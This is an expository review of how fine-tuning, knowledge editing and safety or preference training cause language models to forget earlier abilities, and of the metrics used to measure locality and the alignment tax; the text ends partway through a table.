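Marek and colleagues argue that learning and forgetting don't have to conflict if the objective includes the old data and the model has enough capacity. They cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. For a model with 6 million parameters, that is at most 3 megabytes.

The model of that size which couldn't improve at Spanish without losing English had been pretrained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter. Another, pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter, improved at Spanish without getting worse at English under the same kind of KL penalty on self-generated text. Marek and colleagues also trained models of this size from scratch on various mixtures of the two languages until they stopped improving, and none reached a low loss on both. Forgetting in the usual sense can't explain that result, because those models were trained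 on both languages throughout.

A related experiment trained each model on Spanish until it reached a fixed loss. With a weak penalty, every model reached that loss but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach it within 100 passes through the data, so when a model has little spare capacity, the penalty prevents forgetting by keeping the model from learning the new language.

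Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 46 million parameters. Large models fall between the two extremes. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) note in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter. The Llama model in the Verilog experiment evidently had room for a new programming language, as far as the three tests could detect.

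Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining can make larger models fragile too. They took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model, and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning, though, the checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 points worse at following instructions than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2 points worse on a reasoning test. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint was no better than one with half as much pretraining. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

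One of their experiments is evidence that limited capacity is not the whole explanation. They added random noise to the weights of models with 15 to 90 million parameters, and the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Noise contains nothing to learn, so the damage can't come from new information displacing the old.

Their theory gives another reason, for a simple linear network that learns features of its data one at a time, the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the pretraining loss by $\sigma^2$. It also adds a direction in which noise can do harm, which raises the loss after noise by $c\sigma$, where $c$ depends on the amount of noise. If $c$ is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and noise raises it by 1, but for a feature of strength 0.3 the loss falls by 0.09 and rises by 0.15. Only weak features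 remain late in pretraining, so each new one makes the model worse after noise. They also prove that, in fine-tuning, penalising distance from the original parameters delays the point at which more pretraining does harm, but worsens the fit to the new task.

Rofin and colleagues likewise favour an explanation based on optimisation, and blame the sharpness that develops when developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that supports this explanation in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pretrained pairs of models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one with the usual optimiser and the other with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the update at that point, which favours solutions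 that tolerate small changes to the parameters.

In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens (3,200 per parameter), fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after pretraining with the usual optimiser and 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. The models were compared at equal loss on the code, and the SAM models started with a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss. Model size and amount of pretraining alone therefore don't determine how much a model forgets. Using SAM for only a final 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training still reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. Adding EWC reduced forgetting further, and EWC worked better on SAM models than on the others.

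The choice of pretraining optimiser also affects the tradeoff, and a good pretraining loss does not guarantee that a model will withstand fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW in nearly 600 pretraining runs. With little pretraining data, the Muon models also had the better balance of learning and forgetting after fine-tuning, but with more data the AdamW models overtook them. When the fine-tuning data were mathematical, this happened at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters and at only 10 for models with 600 million.

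Capacity limits what any training method can achieve, as the mixtures of English and Spanish showed, while sharpness affects how much a model forgets as it moves towards a solution within its capacity. Replay can reduce this forgetting. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that OLMo-1B suffered less from overtraining when a fixed share of pretraining text stayed in the fine-tuning data, or when training shifted gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction loss. Marek and colleagues also found that replay reduced forgetting far more than using a larger model did.

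### Learning a document from its own context

A company that wants a model to know its latest documents has only the text, with no answers to imitate and no reward to give. Padmanabhan and colleagues developed distillation via split contexts (DiSC) for this case. The method uses two copies of the model, a frozen teacher and a student. It splits each document at five points, each at the end of a sentence. For each split, the teacher reads everything before it and predicts the next sentence word by word, while the student predicts the same sentence without that earlier text. Training minimises KL(teacher || student) on that sentence.

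Suppose a document reads "The refund period is now 45 days. Customers have 45 days to return an item." With the first sentence in its context, the teacher might give "45" in the second a probability of 0.9. The student, without that sentence, still predicts "30" and gives "45" a probability of 0.01. Training raises the student's probability towards 0.9. The first sentence makes little difference to the predictions for "to return an item", so the two distributions nearly agree there and training barely changes the student's. SFT would raise the probability of every word that the model hadn't predicted with certainty.

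DiSC can therefore teach a model a surprising fact without training it to imitate every incidental choice of wording. But the model learns only what the earlier text makes predictable, so a fact that appears once, in the last sentence, would have little effect. The model would also learn a typing error in the first sentence as easily as a new policy.

The main test used the invented news passages that contradict what the models know. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent.

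| Method | New facts | Instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning, best rate for new facts | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| With TALR weights | 36.9 | 65.8 | 26.5 | 75.6 |
| With KL penalty on the news text | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| With LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning, gentler rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
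| DiSC | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

Plain fine-tuning cost the model about 15 points of instruction following and 25 of mathematics, and neither the KL penalty nor TALR prevented much of this. DiSC learned more of the news and lost 3.0 points on instructions and 5.5 on mathematics. (The paper puts both losses below 5, but its own scores for mathematics differ by 5.5.)

The comparison with the first fine-tuning run, however, overstates DiSC's advantage in retaining skills. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried ten learning rates for DiSC and chose the run that learned most while losing no more than about 5 points on each of the three skills, which partly explains the low losses. When they applied the same rule to plain fine-tuning (the "gentler rate" row), it retained about as much as DiSC but learned less, gaining 20.8 points compared with DiSC's 28.7. DiSC also learned more of the news than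 plain fine-tuning under this rule on the other three models, by 4 to 11 points.

The researchers ran the KL penalty and TALR only at the learning rate that was best for plain fine-tuning, which made the comparison less fair to them. Both methods also worked better on Qwen2.5-3B, where plain fine-tuning on the news lowered the mathematics score from 37.2% to 23.9%, while TALR and the KL penalty kept it above 36%. They scored somewhat lower on the news, at 41.9% and 37.4% respectively, compared with 44.6% for plain fine-tuning.

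The KL penalty had a strength of 0.1, the value at which Riemer and colleagues' models stopped forgetting and almost stopped learning. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it barely reduced forgetting or learning. The effect of a given strength isn't directly comparable across papers, since it depends on the learning rate and on how the code averages the loss. The type of text may also matter. Riemer and colleagues applied the penalty to instructions, whereas Padmanabhan and colleagues applied it to news passages, and a model can keep its predictions on news articles while losing its ability to follow instructions.

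DiSC has so far been tested on only one round of training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that a related form of self-distillation did the most damage when a model was trained on a sequence of tasks, so DiSC's results on a single set of documents may not hold for a model that a company updates every month.

### The newest skills go first

The skills that post-training had improved most also declined most during fine-tuning, so Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its state before post-training.

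The scores support this in part. Post-training had raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score from 27.4% to 49.9%, and fine-tuning on the invented news lowered it to 24.5%, erasing the whole gain. Llama-3.1-8B's score for following instructions had risen from 15.6% to 85.3% and fell back to 68.1%, so it kept about three quarters of its gain. The most striking evidence is that fine-tuning also raised a score that post-training had lowered. Qwen3-8B's score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 56.5% to 47.4% in post-training, then rose to 53.9% after fine-tuning on the news, which has nothing to do with those problems.

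But the same model is also a counterexample. Post-training had lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.4% to 34.7%. Fine-tuning on the news lowered it further, to 26.9%, whereas a return to the earlier state would have raised it.

If post-training skills are the most fragile, a model most needs to rehearse those skills, but text that resembles web pages contains few examples of them. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture that includes such examples. The developers started from Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data are public. They mixed their new data with a sample of those original examples and with conversations and written-out reasoning that the unmodified model had generated.

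## What do knowledge-editing tests show about side effects?

A company that only needs to correct one outdated fact might prefer knowledge editing to training on documents. Knowledge editing changes one fact, or a list of separate facts, by altering a small part of a trained model's parameters. Locality is an explicit goal of these methods, and nearly every paper reports a score for it. But the usual scores can miss large changes in behaviour, and the methods that look safest after one edit often damage a model after thousands of edits.

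### One edit and its tests

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of editing a model to answer that Michael Jordan plays baseball. Three tests show whether the edit worked.

| Test | Sample prompt | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | baseball |
| Generalisation | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" | baseball |
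| Locality | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | basketball, as before |

Many papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". Some also check fluency, to catch a model that answers "baseball baseball baseball".

Most experiments use two datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE contains ordinary factual questions, while CounterFact contains false facts that the model is unlikely to have learned already. CounterFact's locality test uses questions about neighbouring subjects that share the old answer, such as other basketball players. The model passes if it still gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. A broken model that assigned the two probabilities at random would pass about half the time, so a score near 50% is little evidence of locality.

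Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the CounterFact dataset and found a tradeoff between fitting power and locality. They edited one fact at a time in GPT-2 XL, which passed 78.1% of the locality tests before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer made the new answer more probable for 87.9% of paraphrases, but locality fell to 40.4%. When they limited how far each weight could move, locality recovered to 70.3%, but the paraphrase score fell to 48.7%. Their method, ROME, makes a more targeted change and beat both kinds of fine-tuning, with 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on locality.

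### Writing a fact into a matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) depends on finding where a model stores a fact. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the representation of the subject's name. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". Restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the name had a strong effect, mostly through the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

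ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a lookup table. The layer turns the subject into a vector $k$, called the key, and multiplying $k$ by $W$ gives another vector, called the value, which carries what the model has stored about that subject. To edit a fact, ROME first searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer. It then adjusts $W$ so that the subject's key retrieves exactly that value, while changing the values of other keys as little as possible.

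MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edits thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers. It doesn't require an exact match. For new facts with keys $k_i$ and wanted values $m_i$, it looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_k\|\Delta k\|^2.$$

The first term measures how badly the new facts fit. The second, weighted by $\lambda$ (typically 15,000), is the average disturbance to the values of old keys, which MEMIT estimates from a sample of text.

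To see what $\lambda$ does, suppose keys have only two coordinates, which vary independently. Among the old keys, the average square of the first coordinate is 1 and that of the second is 0.01. The new key is (0.6, 0.8). With $\lambda = 100$, the best $\Delta$ makes 39% of the intended change to the new key's value and disturbs old values by about 5% of the size of that intended change. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1 raises these figures to 98% and about 12%.

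In both cases, $\Delta$ acts mainly through the second coordinate, which the old keys barely use. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) enforces this. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions that those keys hardly use, and builds a projection matrix $P$ that removes every other direction from the update. The edit applies $\Delta P$ instead of $\Delta$. If the old keys had no second coordinate, $\Delta P k$ would be zero for all of them, and their values would stay the same however large the edit was. AlphaEdit therefore drops the term that preserves old knowledge. It also adds a term that protects earlier edits.

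The guarantee is only approximate because real keys use every direction a little. Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is at most 0.01. The guarantee also covers only the keys in the sample. Fang and colleagues report that 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B with their method lowered its locality score on CounterFact from 89.5% to 67.9%. With MEMIT, the score fell to 51.6%, about what random probabilities would give.

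The same restraint also doesn't suit every fact. In the two-coordinate example with $\lambda = 100$, a new key of (1, 0) would receive only 1% of the intended change, compared with 39% for (0.6, 0.8). Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), who promote a rival method in *MetaKE*, measured the quantity that determines this share and found that its 95th percentile was about 49 times its 5th percentile on ZsRE, and four to five times on CounterFact. Many editing methods still choose the wanted values under a KL penalty of equal strength for every fact. Liu, Gao and Wu argue that this penalty restricts some edits that the matrix could easily have accommodated and allows others that require changes too large to carry out.

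### A score that rose while behaviour changed

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested how well the locality scores measure locality. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits in one batch and varied $\lambda$, the weight on the preservation term. Good scores should fall as this weight decreases.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ZsRE questions unrelated to the edits. KL divergence is KL(original || edited) for the first token after the question. "Same first choice" is the share of questions whose most probable next token did not change. Token accuracy, the usual locality score on this dataset, is the share of reference-answer tokens that the edited model ranks first.

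| $\lambda$ | KL divergence | Same first choice | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 100% | 38.6% |
| 1,500,000 | 0.92 | 49.5% | 41.1% |
| 150,000 | 3.94 | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| 15,000 | 4.78 | 13.2% | 45.8% |
| 1,500 | 5.02 | 5.6% | 39.1% |
| 150 | 4.76 | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Cutting $\lambda$ from 1,500,000 to the usual 15,000 raised the divergence from 0.92 to 4.78. Token accuracy, the usual score for preserving unrelated knowledge, also rose, from 41.1% to 45.8%. By that score the edited model did better than the unedited one, even though its first choice had changed on nearly 87% of the questions. Token accuracy fell below its original level only when $\lambda$ was 150.

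One reason is that the score compares the edited model with a reference answer, not with the original model. Liu, Xu and colleagues had another language model judge 2,000 answers from the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it found that only about 33% agreed with the reference. On the other questions, the score can't show whether the edit preserved the model's knowledge, because the model didn't have that knowledge before the edit.

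Token accuracy also gives credit for easy guesses. The model is given the earlier tokens of the reference answer when it predicts the next one, a procedure called teacher forcing. After "Massachusetts", a model can predict "Institute of Technology" without using the question. On the questions that Llama had answered differently from the reference, it still got 37.6% of the tokens right. Requiring the whole answer to match word for word is too strict, however, because "MIT" is then marked wrong if the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even where Llama agreed with the reference, it produced the exact wording only 0.5% of the time.

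CounterFact's comparison has a different limitation. It checks only whether the new answer overtakes the old one, so it misses cases where a third answer overtakes both.

The divergence is also an imperfect measure because it covers only the first token of the reply. A model that used to begin with "The" and now begins with the name would show a large change without having lost any knowledge. Some of this probably happened here, because 2,000 edits with short answers could easily teach a model to answer briefly, which would also explain why token accuracy rose. The divergence of 4.78 therefore reflects a large change in behaviour, an unknown part of which is lost knowledge.

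Qwen on ZsRE is also the most extreme case in the study. The same hundredfold cut raised Llama's divergence from 0.05 to 0.66 on ZsRE and from 0.02 to 0.43 on CounterFact. For Qwen on CounterFact, the damage did lower the two-answer score, from 85.5% to 73.8%.

The choice of score can still reverse a comparison between methods. When the researchers edited Llama with ZsRE facts, AlphaEdit had slightly higher token accuracy than MEMIT (45.3% against 43.3%), but it kept the original first choice on only 32.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT. This test used a single batch of edits, whereas AlphaEdit is promoted mainly for its performance on long sequences of edits.

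### Fine-tuning with the right loss

Papers on knowledge editing often include ordinary fine-tuning as a weak baseline. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, suspected that these baselines were badly set up. They studied edits consisting of a whole passage instead of a single fact. In earlier results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UnKEBench, one of their two datasets, the fine-tuned model's answers scored about 40 out of 100 for similarity to the target text. The unedited model scored 63, so fine-tuning seemed to make the answers worse.

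The main fault was in the loss, which some earlier work had applied at a single final position. On AKEW, the other dataset, this version scored 29.4 for reproducing the new text and 56.1 for locality. Applying the loss to every token of the new text, while training the same matrix in the same layer, raised the scores to 100.0 and 80.4. The single-position loss had both low fitting power and poor locality, so a weak fit is not evidence that a method has few side effects.

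The table compares the corrected fine-tuning with AnyEdit, the strongest specialised method tested. In each cell, the first number measures how similar the edited model's output is to the wanted answer on paraphrased questions, and the second measures how similar it is to the original model's output on unrelated prompts.

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning | AnyEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UnKEBench | 99.1 / 81.1 | 91.9 / 86.2 |
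| Llama-3-8B, AKEW | 74.9 / 80.4 | 62.7 / 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UnKEBench | 99.1 / 79.0 | 80.9 / 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AKEW | 77.9 / 76.7 | 57.5 / 82.2 |

Fine-tuning generalised much better in all four comparisons and had lower locality in three. Xiong and colleagues, who are promoting their own training recipe, rank fine-tuning first because they average reliability, generalisation and locality with equal weight. A developer who cared mostly about locality could reasonably choose AnyEdit.

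Their results also show that a general benchmark reveals little about a single edit. None of the seven methods they tested on Llama lowered MMLU accuracy by more than 1.7 points, although similarity to the original output on unrelated prompts fell by 14 to 23 points. Harmless rewording also lowers that similarity, so the real damage is probably somewhere between what the two measures suggest.

### After thousands of edits

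Small disturbances add up when a developer keeps editing the same weights. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, reported two phases of damage as they made one edit after another with ROME or MEMIT. First the score on neighbouring facts fell steadily, and eventually the model broke down. The gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT, which was also less vulnerable to a single destructive edit but sometimes failed to write the new fact.

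Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, measured how a long series of edits affects a model's general abilities. They edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with facts from MQuAKE, a dataset whose questions also test the consequences of an edit. The "New facts" column in the table gives the percentage of edited facts that the model answered correctly in its own words after the last edit. The other columns give percentage scores on multiple-choice science questions (ARC), questions about a passage (SQuADv2) and instruction following (IFEval). GLIME is the researchers' own method.

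| Method | New facts | Science | Passages | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 80.2 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| MEMIT | 1.4 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| GRACE | 3.5 | 80.2 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| WISE | 19.3 | 77.8 | 12.9 | 20.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 77.2 | 65.4 | 48.1 |
| GLIME | 83.0 | 77.2 | 59.6 | 48.6 |

MEMIT destroyed the model and also lost the new facts. GRACE stores edits in a separate memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, so every score stayed exactly the same, but the model answered almost no questions about the new facts. WISE, which also adds a second memory, seems nearly harmless on the science questions, but the model lost most of its ability to answer from a passage or follow instructions. Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern in SFT, where the losses appeared mostly on tests that required writing.

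Teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the earlier tokens of the answer, can exaggerate learning as well as locality. In the same experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's reliability was 98.6% with teacher forcing and 20.1% when the model had to write the answer itself.

AlphaEdit's protection also has a limit. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit**"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), who had no competing method to promote, confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. On Llama-3-8B, reliability on CounterFact was 99.3% after 2,000 edits, 49.0% after 5,000 and 69.4% after 10,000. GPT-J fell to 48.3% and then recovered to 97.8%, but Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether that recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. Jung and colleagues also saw AlphaEdit deteriorate sharply after about 3,000 edits, which makes the first drop more credible.

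General abilities declined too. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had fallen from over 0.8 to under 0.1. XSTest checks that a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. The edits had nothing to do with either kind of request, but the model's XSTest score held only until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

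It isn't clear that refusal itself broke, because a model that writes nonsense will also do badly on a refusal test. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models wrote incoherent text even after 2,000 edits, when their probability-based scores still matched those in the original paper. They couldn't tell whether the editing or the released code caused the incoherence.

### Narrow edits and broad edits

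An edit has to apply to other wordings of the same question but not to similar questions about something else. Li, Xu and Xu (2026) treat this as a problem of scope in *ALOE*. Their method, also called ALOE, gives each edit a gate that opens only when the model's internal state resembles the edited request. They compared it with AlphaEdit and other methods on three datasets, making between 839 and 1,301 edits to each model.

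ALOE's locality was between 98% and 100% on every model and dataset, but only 22% to 47% of paraphrased questions got the new answer, because its gates barely open for paraphrases. On a sample of CounterFact edits, the average opening on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.86 for the original request and 0.06 for a paraphrase. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit answered 80% to 90% of paraphrases correctly, but its locality was only 33% to 58%. Li, Xu and Xu, who are promoting ALOE, call its poor generalisation the method's clearest limitation.

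How much locality is lost for a given amount of generalisation evidently depends on the model and the facts as well as the method. In the same paper, AlphaEdit on the older Llama-2-7B scored 89% for generalisation and 100% for locality on ZsRE, but 13% and 84% on CounterFact.

### When a change should spread

Suppose an edit changes a shop's refund period from 30 days to 45. The model's answer to "Can I return a kettle I bought 40 days ago?" should then change from no to yes, while its answer about the length of the guarantee should stay the same. Researchers call changes that should follow from an edit ripple effects, and have built tests for them, including RippleEdits and ReCoE. If a locality test included the kettle question among its "unrelated" prompts, it would penalise a correct edit and give full marks to a method that changed only the sentence about the refund period, even though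 that method would leave the model inconsistent.

Current editors mostly err by failing to carry an edit over to related facts. An edit made with ROME doesn't change the same fact stated in reverse. As its developers note, a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle as its subject, so changing both takes two edits. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, a model edited with AlphaEdit correctly answered 60.4% of direct questions about the edited facts, but only 7.9% of questions that required combining an edited fact with another. For GLIME, the figures were 83.0% and 18.4%. Part of the gap may reflect the difficulty models ordinarily have with two-step questions.

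Stronger preservation can make this worse, because if a model has stored a consequence of the old fact as a separate fact, a penalty or projection that protects all other stored facts will protect that outdated consequence too. Choosing prompts for a locality test, or old text for a KL penalty, therefore requires deciding what the new fact implies, which can't be determined by measuring the distance between models.

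Locality and the spread of consequences can improve together, though. GLIME mixes its edits with general training on prompts unrelated to the edited facts, each with a pair of replies, one marked as better. When Jung and colleagues removed that training, direct answers about the edited facts stayed at about 83%, but locality fell from 37.9% to 18.7%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing at random among the four options. The model may have chosen the outdated answer, an unrelated answer or the option for being uncertain, or it may have stopped choosing an option.

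## What does safety and preference training cost in capabilities?

In most experiments on forgetting, the model learns a skill or a set of facts, and its refusal behaviour is one of the things it may lose. In safety training, the model learns to refuse harmful requests and may get worse at mathematics or reading comprehension, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Training less hard usually reduces both the tax and the safety gain. Some methods have achieved a better trade-off by rehearsing old text, averaging the old and new parameters, choosing better data, or no longer training on examples that the model already handles well.

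### The first measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, asked whether aligned models would be weaker than raw ones. They began with a very mild intervention, a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. With this prompt, small models wrote worse Python programs, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better ones. The prompt slightly lowered scores at every size on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. They also trained the prompt's effect into the parameters by minimising KL(original with the prompt || model without it), which again slightly lowered Lambada scores. They warned that more intensive methods might weaken capabilities more.

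One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that small models scored much worse after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge and language. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and scored about the same as before when it also contained worked examples. Bai and colleagues call this improvement an "alignment bonus" and warn that research on small models alone could mislead people about large ones. Since the bonus disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, RLHF probably taught the large models how to respond to a question without examples, and little about the subjects tested.

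Larger models do not always avoid the tax, though. A month earlier, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had described InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters, trained with RLHF. Scores fell on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on translation from French, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement with Bai and colleagues, who used mostly multiple-choice tests. The only test on which their large models did not improve was TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself. Joshi and colleagues later found a similar pattern in SFT.

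### Two remedies in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax because a high one would encourage people to use models that are more capable but unaligned. They tested two remedies, both of which appear in their training objective:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right].$$

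Here $r$ is the reward for the model's answer $y$ to a customer's prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model at the start of RL. On average, the second term is a penalty of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{SFT model})$ on those prompts. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, is ordinary next-token training on pretraining text $z$, which is a form of replay.

Raising $\beta$ reduced the reward considerably, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. Raising $\gamma$ worked much better, and at one setting it reversed the losses on both tests while hardly lowering the reward. People who compared the answers liked the models about equally with and without the pretraining text, so adding that text reduced the capability losses at a similar level of alignment.

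Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they used the original GPT-3 as the penalty's reference instead of the SFT model, which suggests that the penalty didn't fail because the SFT model had already lost some ability. It more likely failed because it applied only to customers' prompts, where a penalty does little to protect reading comprehension or translation. Replay only partly fixed the problem. The final InstructGPT models beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

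These results concern preference training more than safety training. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training and let the model comply with harmful requests.

### Averaging the old and new parameters

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin et al., 2023) compared a wider range of remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data are public. Its main version of RLHF samples 32 answers to each prompt, fine-tunes the model on the highest-reward answer, and repeats. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined. Early stopping, LoRA, and penalties on changes to the parameters or outputs all reduced these declines but also reduced the reward.

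The most effective remedy left the training alone and averaged each parameter's values before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, a parameter that RLHF had moved from 1 to 2 becomes 1.4. Varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 produces a series of models between the original and the fully trained one, without any further training. Plotting reward against retained ability for these models gives a better tradeoff curve than nearly all the other methods did, meaning that the averaged models had usually lost less ability at the same reward.

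Averaging also beat KL penalties of three strengths. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that this sample of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens was too small to cover every ability.

Lin and colleagues explain why averaging works using a simplified model in which each network relies on many weak features. The networks before and after RLHF use partly different features, and their average can draw on both sets, so it is less likely to fail when some features do. Averaging should help most in the early layers, where different tasks have more in common. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the test scores improved.

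They then let $\alpha$ differ between early, middle and late layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a finished chat model, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, with smaller improvements in common sense and translation. The average $\alpha$ was 0.2, which is only a fifth of the way to the trained model by the formula. That is hard to reconcile with a higher win rate, so the two weights may be swapped at this point in the paper.

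Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some tax remained. They tried three learning rates for their RLHF method and used the highest, 0.00001, in the main experiments. They did not compare a lower rate as a remedy, though it might have removed part of the tax that averaging removed. In Sanyal and colleagues' image experiments, the example-weighting method FLOW beat averaging.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

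Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can also damage this reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, and compared two datasets. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed thought before each refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

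| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| SFT on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal made the model much safer but lowered its reasoning score by 30.9 points, to below the 40.8 scored by the ordinary chat model from which other researchers had built s1.1-32B. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. On these figures alone, the milder data preserved more reasoning ability but improved safety less.

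Part of the loss under DirectRefusal may occur because a model trained on 1,000 examples of a brief thought followed by a refusal learns to stop thinking early, or to refuse, on mathematics too. Huang and colleagues also trained for five passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00005, the same rate as in Joshi and colleagues' more destructive tool-use run.

Safety training can also reduce a model's capabilities without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, it lost 8.1 points on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

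*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, December 2025) compared SFT with RL for safety training, using a tenth of that learning rate for SFT. In the RL method, a separate reward model scores the model's own answers, and training includes a KL penalty. Each cell of the table gives the harmlessness score on AttaQ (0 to 1), the refusal rate on AIR-Bench (0 to 1), and the average accuracy on four reasoning tests (%).

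| Safety training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 / 0.26 / 54.5 | 0.73 / 0.40 / 67.7 |
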